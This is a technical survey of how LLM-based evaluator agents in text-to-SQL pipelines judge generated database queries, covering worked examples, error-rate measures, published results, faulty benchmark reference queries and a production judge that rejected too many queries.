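# Why LLM-based evaluator agents accept plausible but wrong database queries

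## How query-generation pipelines use an evaluator

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for getting data out of relational databases. It lets people who don't know SQL query a database directly. Large language models now do this translation, and data platforms such as AWS, Databricks and Snowflake offer assistants that use them. Similar systems write SPARQL and Cypher, which are query languages for databases that store facts as networks of linked items.

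Many of these systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One agent, the generator, writes a query from the user's question. Another, the evaluator, accepts or rejects the query. Researchers also call the evaluator a verifier, judge, critic or reviewer. A characteristic failure of evaluators is to accept queries that run and return believable data but answer a different question from the one the user asked.

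### Tables, queries and joins

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Its schema describes the tables' names, their columns, the type of data in each column and the links between tables. A query names the columns the user wants, the tables that hold them and the conditions that rows must meet. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, a table of cities with columns for country, name and population. A request for British cities of more than five million people becomes `SELECT city_name FROM cities WHERE country = 'UK' AND population > 5000000`, and the database returns London.

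Most real questions need data from more than one table, so the query has to use a join, which pairs rows from two tables wherever a column in the first matches a column in the second. The choice of columns determines what the join means, but the database does not check that choice. If both columns hold whole numbers, the database will pair rows with equal values, even if the numbers refer to different things.

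A question about a Czech bank shows what can go wrong. It comes from BIRD, a widely used set of test questions for text-to-SQL systems, and Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, use it as their running example. The user wants to know how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. BIRD supplies two hints: the column `A2` holds region names, and female means `gender = 'F'`. The generator's query had three faults. It spelled the branch `jesenik`, it looked for the gender `Female`, and it joined clients to accounts by matching client numbers with account numbers. With the first two faults mended, the query looks like this, slightly simplified:

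```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.client_id)
FROM client c
JOIN account a ON a.account_id = c.client_id
JOIN district d ON d.district_id = a.district_id
WHERE d.A2 = 'Jesenik' AND c.gender = 'F';
```

The third line pairs client 100 with account 100, regardless of who owns that account. The correct query joins clients directly to districts. It doesn't need the account table, because every client in this database has an account.

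| Version of the query | Filters | Join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Filters mended | right | wrong | 23 |
| Right query | right | right | 26 |

A simple rule can flag a count of zero for a bank branch because zero looks odd, but a count of 23 looks plausible. The correct count is 26, and 23 is close only by luck, since the 23 women the query counted may not be among those 26. To reject the query, an evaluator has to notice that `client_id` and `account_id` identify different things.

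### Syntax errors and semantic errors

A query with a syntax error breaks SQL's grammar or refers to a table or column that does not exist. The database returns an error message instead of running it, so these mistakes are easy to find. A query with a semantic error runs but does not answer the question. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for students without friends. The query uses `INTERSECT` where it needs `EXCEPT`, so it lists the students who have friends.

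Liu and colleagues found that 658 of the 667 errors that CodeS, a language model specialised for SQL, made on BIRD were semantic, as were 168 of its 170 errors on Spider, an older and easier benchmark. Systems also tend to remove syntax errors before an evaluator starts work. *SQLFixAgent* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the same model write four candidate queries and passes on the first one that runs. An evaluator that only catches queries that fail to run would therefore find almost no errors.

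The two groups define semantic errors differently. Gong and colleagues count a query as an error when it returns the wrong answer on the database at hand. Liu and colleagues also include queries that return the right answer on today's data but would fail on other data. For example, if the Jesenik query had no gender filter and all the branch's clients happened to be women, it would return the correct count, but Liu and colleagues would still classify it as a semantic error.

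### The stages of a pipeline

A typical pipeline starts with schema linking, which finds the tables and columns relevant to the question. This step is needed because a company's database can hold far more tables than a model handles well in one prompt. The generator then writes one or more candidate queries, and the system runs them. If a query fails, a model uses the error message to try to repair it. If several candidates run without errors, a common way to select one is self-consistency, where the system samples several queries from one model and keeps the one whose result appears most often. The evaluator then judges the remaining query.

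Real designs merge or reorder these steps. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) describes two examples. CHASE-SQL writes candidate queries using several lines of reasoning, then corrects and ranks them. Alpha-SQL uses a search algorithm to choose whether to link, write or revise at each step. In systems like these, the evaluator may be a separate agent or a judging step inside the agent that repairs or ranks queries.

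Pipelines use an evaluator because SQL queries, unlike most code, come with no test cases to run, as *PV-SQL* (2026) points out. Simple substitutes for tests look at how far the generator's samples agree, or how probable the model found its own output. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compared several such signals on hard questions over multiple tables and found that they perform about equally well and mostly measure whether the generator is consistent with itself. Unlike these signals, an evaluator can compare the question with the computation that the query performs. When this works, the user gets a warning, a benefit that Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, describe as turning silent failures into explicit abstentions.

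### What goes in and what comes out

Liu and colleagues define the evaluator's task as a function that takes the question, the database and the query and returns true or false. In practice, "the database" usually means a text version of the schema, perhaps with sample values and documentation such as BIRD's hints. Some evaluators also receive part of the query's result. The judge in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) receives the question, the schema, the SQL and the first ten rows of the result. It works on a synthetic copy of a telecom company's customer table.

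Extra material of this sort helps. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a judge that received the SQL and its output accepted wrong answers a little over half as often as it did without them. But how much a preview can reveal depends on the question. The Jesenik query returns a single number, so the evaluator gets the complete result and learns only that it is 23.

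Evaluators' outputs vary more than their inputs. Gong and colleagues tested a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1, which counts as a yes above 0.5. The telecom judge picks one of three grades: faithful, minor issue or unfaithful. The critic in *EvoSQL* (2026) gives either a single score or the average of several scores on a rubric, but the result of running the query can override it. A query that fails gets −1, and one that returns nothing gets 0. Other evaluators write prose. The critique agent in *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) explains the flaws it finds and supplies a corrected query, so it is also partly a generator.

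Each of these outputs becomes a decision to accept or reject the query once someone sets a rule for interpreting it. A score needs a threshold, a middle grade has to count as either acceptance or rejection, and a critique counts as acceptance if it leaves the query unchanged. The same evaluator looks lenient or strict depending on the rule.

### Four designs

*MAC-SQL* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and much-copied arrangement of three agents. The Selector cuts the schema down to the relevant part, the Decomposer splits the question into simpler ones and writes the SQL, and the Refiner runs the query and repairs it. The Refiner checks that the syntax is correct, the query executes, and the result is not empty. The query that returns 23 passes all three checks. The query that returns zero may also pass, because a `COUNT` query always returns one row, even when the count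 is zero. Gong and colleagues' check for abnormal results covers this case by treating a column of all zeros as suspect.

Cen and colleagues added an agent, SQLReviewer, that checks the query's meaning. It follows "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers explain code line by line to a toy to find mistakes. The agent takes the role of a database administrator and checks each part of the SQL against the question. If it finds no fault, the original query becomes the final answer. Otherwise, a second agent rephrases the question in several ways to obtain new candidate queries, and a third chooses among them.

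*From Questions to Queries* (Khosravi Kazazi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for geographic databases whose evaluator both reads the query and runs it. Four agents interpret the question, match it to the schema, plan the logic and write the SQL. A fifth, the Review Agent, runs the query over a read-only connection with a limit of ten rows and passes those rows to a language model, which judges whether they answer the question. It can also confirm that every column exists, that values have the right type and that units and coordinate systems fit. The researchers graded the results by hand and found that review raised the number of correct queries on a general benchmark from 187 to 221 out of 272, leaving 51 wrong. On 90 geographic questions of their own, it raised accuracy from 76.7% to 87.7%.

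SPARQL pipelines work similarly. *MetaboT* (Bekbergenova, Pradi and colleagues, 2025) lets chemists ask questions of a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, about compounds in plants. One agent looks up the official identifier of each plant, compound class or protein in outside catalogues such as Wikidata, so the model does not have to recall it. Another writes and runs the query. A "Validator Agent" checks whether the question suits the database, but it does so before the query is written. Once a query has run, the system rewrites it only if it produced an error or no results, and at most once. With GPT-4o as its model, the pipeline answered 83.67% of 49 test questions correctly, against 8.16% for GPT-4o alone. Much of that difference probably comes from the identifier lookup, since wrong identifiers were among the main faults of the model on its own, and little of it can come from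 judging finished queries.

### Benchmarks and measures

Two benchmarks supply most of the evidence on evaluators. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had eleven students write 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries over 200 databases from 138 subject areas. The databases in the test portion do not appear in the training portion, so a system cannot succeed by memorising schemas. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced BIRD, which is closer to working conditions. It has 95 databases with 33.4 gigabytes of data, and its questions often need outside knowledge. Hints that supply this knowledge raised the accuracy of one early model, T5-Large, from 9.7% to 19.8% on BIRD's development set, the 1,534 questions that most studies use.

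Each test question comes with a reference query, often called gold SQL, that people wrote or checked and that counts as the right answer. The usual score, execution accuracy, counts a query as right if it returns the same result as the reference query on a given database. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2026) stress in *SpotIt* that this score is too generous, because two different queries can return the same result by coincidence. Khosravi Kazazi and colleagues avoided the score because it fails a good query that adds a helpful extra column.

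Liu and colleagues found semantic errors in 106 reference queries in BIRD's development set (6.91%) and 16 in Spider's (1.55%). BIRD's training data is worse. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, corrected errors in 61% of the roughly 2,500 training items they kept. A single model trained on the cleaned items reached human-level accuracy without a pipeline, while elaborate pipelines had stayed more than ten points behind human experts. Faulty reference queries also distort measurements of evaluators, because an evaluator that correctly rejects a query with the same fault is marked wrong.

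Studies measure an evaluator's quality in many ways. A hypothetical example shows how the main measures relate. Suppose a generator writes 100 queries, 70 right and 30 wrong. The evaluator accepts 63 of the right queries and 15 of the wrong ones, and the system returns no answer when the evaluator rejects a query.

| Measure | Definition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (FAR) | share of wrong queries that the evaluator accepts | 15 of 30 = 50% |
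| False rejection rate (FRR) | share of right queries that the evaluator rejects | 7 of 70 = 10% |
| Precision of accepted queries | share of accepted queries that are right | 63 of 78 = 81% |
| Coverage | share of questions that get an answer | 78 of 100 = 78% |
| Youden's J | share of right queries accepted minus share of wrong queries accepted | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement between two raters, corrected for chance | 0.43 |

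Youden's J is 0 when the evaluator cannot tell right queries from wrong ones. Kappa measures how far the evaluator's agreement with the truth exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The evaluator's verdict matches the truth in 78 of 100 cases (63 correct acceptances and 15 correct rejections). Two raters who accepted 78% and 70% of the queries at random would agree 61.2% of the time, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612), or about 0.43.

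Raw agreement can make a poor evaluator look good. One that accepted all 100 queries would agree with the truth 70% of the time, with a FAR of 100% and both J and kappa at 0. Precision depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. With a weaker generator that gets only 40 queries in 100 right, the original evaluator would accept 36 right queries and 30 wrong ones. Its precision would drop from 81% to 55%, although the evaluator is no worse than before. The false acceptance and false rejection rates do not change with the proportion of right queries in this way, so they are a better basis for comparing studies. They are often easy to calculate from published results. For example, Gong and colleagues report recall, the share of wrong queries that a method detects, and the FAR is one minus recall.

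## How often evaluators accept wrong queries

When an evaluator only reads a query and says whether it is right, studies have found that it accepts from about 13% to 92% of wrong queries. The choice of model explains little of this range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, accepted 14% of the wrong queries in one study and up to 92% in another, although both studies took their questions from BIRD. The studies differed in where the wrong queries came from, how the researchers presented the task to the model, and how carefully they had cleaned the reference queries.

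### Near misses from a strong generator

To test evaluators on the kind of wrong query a good system produces, Alrashed and colleagues had a state-of-the-art generator answer the questions in three benchmarks and kept its mistakes, which they call near misses. Randomly damaged SQL would have been too easy to reject. The benchmarks were Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller set of practical questions over eight databases from the data-science site Kaggle.

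The researchers labelled the queries by execution accuracy, ignoring column order, and ignoring row order unless the reference query sorted the rows. By this standard, the generator got 73% of its queries right overall: 83% on Spider, 59% on BIRD and 57% on KaggleDBQA. The researchers also included the reference queries in the test, labelled as right. Their FRR therefore covers the reference queries and the generator's correct queries, while their FAR covers only the generator's wrong ones.

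The evaluator was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, run as a fresh instance without the generator's context. In the simplest arrangement, direct critique, it received the question, the SQL and a schema with column descriptions and example values, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt came from TrustSQL, an earlier benchmark for systems that may decline to answer. Many pipelines use a check like this because it takes little compute and time. Here it took one model call and about eight seconds per query.

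Direct critique accepted 77.5% of the wrong queries and rejected 6.2% of the right ones. Youden's J is therefore only about 0.16.

The pooled J of 0.16 slightly overstates how well the evaluator spots errors. Within each benchmark J is lower, at 0.13 on BIRD, 0.13 on Spider and 0.10 on KaggleDBQA. The evaluator rejects more queries, both right and wrong, on BIRD than on Spider. Because most of the wrong queries come from BIRD and most of the right ones from Spider, pooling makes this difference between benchmarks look like an ability to spot errors.

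Question difficulty has a similar effect. On BIRD's simple questions, direct critique accepted 81% of the wrong queries and rejected 10% of the right ones. On the challenging questions, it accepted 60% of the wrong queries and rejected 20% of the right ones. FAR is therefore lower on challenging questions partly because direct critique rejects complicated SQL more often, whether or not it is correct. But direct critique also distinguishes right from wrong queries better on these questions, with J rising from 0.09 to 0.20.

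### Other measurements

Gong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether BIRD queries answered their questions, yes or no. The same model had written the queries using four systems: a basic prompt containing the schema; MAC-SQL; DIN-SQL, which breaks the task into steps and then corrects its own output; and CHESS, a team of agents that retrieves relevant database content before writing the SQL. The evaluator caught 10% of the wrong queries from the basic prompt, 8% from MAC-SQL, 43% from DIN-SQL and 16% from CHESS. Gong and colleagues do not report false rejection rates, but these can be estimated from the precision of the evaluator's rejections and each system's accuracy.

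Liu and colleagues obtained much lower false acceptance rates. Their benchmark has 1,019 right and 999 wrong queries for BIRD questions. Two doctoral students first removed faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions. The team collected queries from RESDSQL, a system built on a smaller pre-trained language model, from CodeS, and from CHESS running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They labeled each query right or wrong by comparing its result with that of the reference query. As an evaluator, GPT-4o had a false acceptance rate of about 15% and a false rejection rate of about 32%.

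Some evaluators learn the task from labelled queries instead of relying on a prompt. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compared two of them on 1,521 generated queries from BIRD databases that neither had seen in training. GradeSQL-7B is a language model fine-tuned to score queries. TraceSQL is a small decision-tree classifier that uses 67 features, such as whether the query contains `DISTINCT` and whether the schema supports its joins. GradeSQL-7B was 57% accurate and TraceSQL was 62% accurate. About 57% of the queries were right, so GradeSQL-7B did no better than an evaluator that accepted everything. The false acceptance and rejection rates can be calculated from the results for individual databases.

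| Study | Evaluator | Queries from | FAR | FRR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MAC-SQL | 92% | 3% | 0.05 |
| | | basic prompt | 90% | 5% | 0.05 |
| | | CHESS | 84% | 7% | 0.08 |
| | | DIN-SQL | 57% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Alrashed and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | one strong generator | 78% | 6% | 0.16 |
| Shukla and colleagues | GradeSQL-7B | BIRD candidates | 46% | 40% | 0.14 |
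| | TraceSQL | BIRD candidates | 41% | 35% | 0.24 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | RESDSQL, CodeS, CHESS | 33% | 14% | 0.53 |
| | GPT-4o | same | 15% | 32% | 0.54 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same | 14% | 33% | 0.53 |

### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the spread comes from differences in strictness. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both reached 76.81% accuracy on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but GPT-4o accepted few wrong queries and rejected many right ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse. Their J values are almost equal, so they distinguish right queries from wrong ones about equally well but differ in how readily they accept a query.

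The format of the evaluator's answer can also affect the FAR. When Gong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a confidence score between 0 and 1 and accepted anything above 0.5, the FAR rose to between 82% and 97%. The scores still gave some indication of correctness, since a randomly chosen right query outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% by chance. A higher threshold would have caught more errors but also rejected more correct queries.

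Strictness cannot be the only difference between the two studies, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have a similar J in both. Its J was 0.53 in one and between 0.05 and 0.33 in the other.

DIN-SQL's results suggest that how often an evaluator accepts wrong queries depends heavily on the kind of error. A mechanical check for filters that match no rows caught 47% of DIN-SQL's wrong queries, but only 8% of MAC-SQL's and 11% of CHESS's. Many of DIN-SQL's mistakes were therefore crude, like the misspelled branch name in the Jesenik query, and the evaluator also caught its wrong queries most often. Similarly, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* found that GPT-4o-mini ranked a right query above a wrong one 72% of the time when it had written the queries itself, and 68% of the time when the stronger GPT-4.1-mini had written them. Better generators make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes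 that remain seem to be harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues' test was easier in this respect, because two of its three sources were older and weaker generators. They also removed ambiguous questions and faulty reference queries, which eliminated many cases in which an evaluator could disagree with the label for good reason. Gong and colleagues compared queries with BIRD's own reference queries. Their evaluator also judged queries written by the same model, which may make it more lenient.

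The mix of right and wrong queries affects an evaluator's accuracy but not its FAR. The evaluator in Gong and colleagues' study judged 68.0% of CHESS's queries correctly, but accepting every query would have scored 67.9%.

None of these studies varies the generator, the prompt and the labels separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. Alrashed and colleagues' design comes closest to the working conditions of a pipeline with a good generator and an evaluator that only reads the query.

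### Newer evaluators

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer recent. Newer models do better. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini accepted 35.7% of wrong queries and rejected 4.7% of correct ones, but the test included only 42 wrong queries, all on a single table.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, published in November 2026, reports the most recent measurement. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, queried a database of 45,441 experimental solar cells and answered questions about it in prose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 evaluated the answers, 52.6% of which were right. When it saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers and rejected about 16% of the right ones. When it also saw the SQL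 and up to 50 rows of results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones.

Reading the SQL let the evaluator catch some subtle mistakes, including queries that computed a mean where the question asked for a median and a loose text filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with tin–lead alloy cells. J rose from about 0.38 to 0.50, roughly the level the older models reached on Liu and colleagues' cleaned benchmark.

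Unlike in an ordinary text-to-SQL test, the evaluator in this study judged prose rather than SQL, all the questions came from one scientific field, and many asked for statistics over large numbers of records. But the evaluator was far stronger than the generator, which should have made the errors easier to find, and it still accepted a quarter of the wrong answers.

An overall acceptance rate can hide such errors. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 52.2% of the database answers when given the SQL and results, almost exactly the share that were right. A team that used this rate to estimate its system's accuracy would have been very close, but only because the evaluator happened to accept about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

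### What an acceptance is worth

A user who receives an accepted query wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, the precision of accepted queries, depends on three numbers: the share *p* of the generator's queries that are right, the FRR and the FAR. The evaluator accepts a share *p*(1 − FRR) of all queries correctly and a share (1 − *p*)FAR by mistake, so

```text
precision = p(1 − FRR) / [ p(1 − FRR) + (1 − p)FAR ]
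```

In Alrashed and colleagues' experiment, *p* was 0.73, so 73 of every 100 queries were right. Direct critique accepted about 68 of those and about 21 of the 27 wrong ones, or about 89 in total. The unrounded figures give a precision of 76.6%. The published precision is 76.4%, with a coverage of 89.5%. The two precision values differ slightly because of rounding and because the published FRR includes the reference queries.

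A single acceptance by direct critique thus raised the chance that a query was right from 73% to about 76%. Rejections were not very reliable either. Of the roughly 11 queries the evaluator rejected, about six were wrong and four or five were right.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of right queries to wrong ones:

```text
odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − FRR) / FAR
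```

The last factor measures how much evidence an acceptance provides. For direct critique it is 0.938 / 0.775, or 1.21, so the odds rise from 2.70 to 3.27. If the factor were 1, an acceptance would leave the odds unchanged. Because 1 − FRR can never exceed 1, once an evaluator accepts nearly all right queries, only a lower FAR can make its acceptances much more informative.

The benchmarks give much the same picture separately. The last column below applies the formula to the published rates.

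| Benchmark | Right before | FAR | FRR | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 83.5% | 83.9% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| BIRD | 58.7% | 74.7% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| KaggleDBQA | 57.0% | 86.0% | 3.9% | 59.7% |

Accepted queries are correct far more often on Spider than on BIRD, mainly because the generator writes more correct queries on Spider. The evaluator raised the share of correct queries by only two to four percentage points on each benchmark.

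For 95% of accepted queries to be right with the same generator and FRR, the evaluator must raise the odds that a query is right from 2.70 to 19, a factor of about 7. That requires a FAR of about 13%. GPT-4o came close to that FAR on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but its FRR was 32%. If its rates carried over to a generator that is right 73% of the time, 93% of accepted queries would be right, but the system would answer only 54% of questions. With the rates of Claude Opus 5.5 when given the SQL and results, 89% of accepted queries would be right and the system would answer 62% of questions. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because those evaluators were tested on errors from weaker generators.

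### Faulty reference queries

All these rates are accurate only if the labels are correct. When a reference query is wrong, a generated query that answers the question correctly will usually return different data and be labeled wrong. If an evaluator accepts that query, its decision is mistakenly counted as a false acceptance.

Alrashed and colleagues studied a second kind of evaluator, which runs the query on a small set of invented data and compares the result with an expected answer. It often rejected reference queries, and in many of those cases the reference query was in fact wrong. For example, one question in KaggleDBQA asked for the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006, but the reference query filtered for `NY`.

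The check rejected the reference query but accepted the generator's query for the same question in 358 cases, and rejected both in 709. The researchers drew 15 cases at random from each group in each benchmark, 90 in all, and examined them by hand to see whether the benchmark was at fault, meaning that its SQL was wrong or its question was ambiguous. The benchmark was at fault in 43 of the 45 cases where the check accepted the generator's query, and in 20 of the 45 where it rejected both.

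Scaling this up gives about 674 faulty items, with a 99% confidence interval from 359 to 910. The true number could be higher, because the researchers did not examine reference queries that had passed the check.

The correction lowers the check's FAR from 0.595 to about 0.41, with a 99% interval from 0.325 to 0.498, and its FRR from 0.169 to about 0.04. The researchers were auditing their own method, and someone else might have judged some of the ambiguous questions differently. But even the upper end of the FAR interval is well below the original 0.595.

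They did not repeat the exercise for direct critique, so its FAR of 0.775 may be too high as well. A rough calculation indicates by how much. If a share *m* of the queries labelled wrong are actually right, then

```text
measured FAR = (1 − m) × true FAR + m × (1 − true FRR)
```

The drop from 0.595 to 0.41 implies that *m* was about a third, provided that the synthetic-data check accepted nearly all of the mislabelled queries. If direct critique accepted those queries as readily as other right ones, its true FAR would be about 0.70. This correction is smaller than for the synthetic-data check because direct critique accepts most wrong queries anyway, so excluding the mislabelled ones changes its rate less. On the same assumptions, the generator would be right about 82% of the time, and an acceptance would raise this to about 86%, still a gain of around four points. This estimate leaves out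 wrong queries labelled "right".

Other audits have found even more errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow, a much harder successor to Spider. An AI agent first tested each item by running up to 30 rounds of its own queries against the database, then wrote a report. SQL experts checked every item the agent had flagged and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere. They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD items and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow items. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter account of the project by Jin, Choi and colleagues, gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow, based on an earlier version of that benchmark.

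The errors fall into four types, and an item can have more than one:

| Type of error | Share of faulty BIRD items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SQL does not match the question's logic | 29% | The question excludes the boundary values, but `BETWEEN` includes them |
| SQL misreads the data or schema | 58% | A query about schools also counts school districts |
| Wrong domain knowledge | 11% | A hint equates grades 1 to 12 with K-12, which includes kindergarten |
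| Ambiguous question | 30% | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

These rates are far above the 6.91% that Liu and colleagues found in BIRD's development set, but the studies used different methods and counted different errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each query, confirmed its findings by hand and counted only semantic errors in the SQL. Jin and Zhu's agent could also query the data, without which the most common type of error can't be detected, and they included ambiguous questions and misleading hints in their count. The telecom audit, which also tested its judges on BIRD's financial database, identified 27 faulty reference queries out of 106 there, or 25.5%. The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on what the auditor counts, but an estimate of a few per cent now looks much too low.

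To measure how the faults affect scores, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD items, 48 of which needed changes, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, while CodeS's fell from 56% to 52%. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 results per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Some results changed because the systems received clearer questions and wrote different queries.

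The effect on an evaluator is clearest where only the reference query changed. CHESS had 38 queries labelled wrong in the original sample. Correcting the reference query alone changed the verdict for 12 of them, and in 11 of those 12 cases CHESS's original query matched the corrected reference. So at least 29% of the CHESS queries labelled wrong were correct. That is close to the share implied by Alrashed and colleagues' correction, although the sample is small and the generators differ.

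Mislabelling of this size cannot explain the highest false acceptance rates. An evaluator that accepts 92% of queries labelled wrong and 97% of those labelled right accepts almost everything. Its FAR would still be around 90% if a third of the queries labelled wrong were relabelled as right.

### Right results from wrong queries

Execution accuracy can also err in the generous direction, by passing a wrong query that happens to return the right data. Alrashed and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a question about how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. Leaving out the filter for the county, the two candidate answers are

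```sql
SELECT COUNT(city)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT city)
```

`COUNT(city)` counts rows that have a city, while `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` counts each city once. Every city in Orange County has one row, so both queries return the same number. The table has 36 rows for Loudoun County but only 16 different cities, so `COUNT(city)` would return 36.

In this case the reference query was `COUNT(city)`, and the generator wrote the better version. Had the generator written `COUNT(city)`, its query would have received the label "right" whether or not the reference used `DISTINCT`, because both versions return the same number for Orange County. An evaluator that correctly rejected the query for counting rows instead of cities would then be scored as having made a false rejection.

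A wrong query can pass because the reference query has the same mistake, just as it can pass because of a coincidence in the data. When Jin and colleagues corrected only the reference queries in their sample, six queries from OpenSearch-SQL, another system on BIRD's leaderboard, were no longer judged correct. In four of the six, both the system and the human annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a `COUNT`, so their results matched.

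*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often execution accuracy accepts wrong queries and rejects correct ones. The sample was 200 generated queries for BIRD questions, including 100 that returned the same result as the reference query and 100 that did not. Three experts with more than three years of SQL experience judged each query independently and then settled their disagreements. They found that 21 of the 100 queries with matching results were wrong and 17 of the 100 with different results were correct.

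Their examples use the question of which student has the highest score. A query limited to students under 19 is wrong, but it passes if the database has no older students. A query that returns every student with the top score fails if two students are tied and the reference query returns only one, even though it gives the fuller answer.

These numbers limit how well any evaluator could score in such a test. Measured against execution accuracy, an evaluator that agreed with the experts on all 200 queries would appear to accept 17% of wrong queries and reject 21% of right ones. Its J would be 0.62 instead of 1.

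The best results in the table above, with J just over 0.5, are not far below that. The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues first cleaned their reference queries, which removed one source of mislabelling. But they still judged queries by comparing results on a single database. By their own definition, a query that gives the right answer only on today's data contains a semantic error, yet this procedure labels it as right. Some of GPT-4o's 32% false rejections may therefore have been correct.

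Better test data can remove some of these coincidences. In their corrected sample, Jin and Zhu changed the database for six of the 100 questions, adding rows that make wrong queries return different results. For a question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, they added a made-up driver with a lap time of just over eleven minutes. The original reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00", so it would no longer find the slowest lap.

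## Leniency, strictness and what prompts change

How well an evaluator tells right queries from wrong ones (its discrimination) is separate from how suspicious a query must look before the evaluator rejects it (its bar). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, differed on Liu and colleagues' benchmark mainly in where they set the bar. In the experiments below, changing the prompt often moves the bar a long way but improves discrimination much less.

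### Measuring discrimination and the bar

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to language models. In this picture, the evaluator assigns each query a level of suspicion. Wrong queries look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The evaluator rejects every query above a certain level, called the criterion, and the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d prime"). If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

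```text
d′ = z(1 − FAR) − z(FRR)
```

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both come out at about 1.5. Direct critique in Alrashed and colleagues' experiment comes out at about 0.8.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J for choosing evaluators because, unlike kappa, it does not change with the proportion of right and wrong cases. However, J still depends on how strict the evaluator is. An evaluator that rejects almost everything has a J near 0 even if it can tell right queries from wrong ones well, so it helps to look at *d′* as well.

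A single error rate cannot show which property has changed. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, demonstrated this with solutions to mathematics problems. Before a model judged a solution, they showed it an exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an equally long exchange about something else, this lowered the FRR by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in every combination of three models and five wordings.

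The models also caught slightly fewer of the faulty solutions, so the change may not reflect better judgement. The researchers found a clear shift in the criterion in 13 of the 15 combinations, but no clear gain in *d′* in any. Their test was only half as sensitive to changes in *d′* as to shifts in the criterion, so it could have missed a small gain.

### A production evaluator that rejected too much

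The evaluators in the previous section mostly erred by accepting wrong queries. Haowei Liu, Wu and Fang, in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, describe one that wrongly rejected queries instead. The evaluator, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, made the final check in a pipeline that produces pairs of questions and SQL queries for testing and training text-to-SQL systems. The pipeline's output also feeds an analysts' tool with about 30 daily users. The audit began because analysts kept finding plausible queries that gpt-4o-mini had rejected for unsound reasons.

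All the queries run on one table with 43 columns and 604,146 synthetic telecom customers. The table keeps the awkward features of the company's real data. It stores true/false values as text and measures data usage in bytes. In the columns on customers' interests, more than 80% of the values are missing, and a missing value can mean either "not interested" or "unknown".

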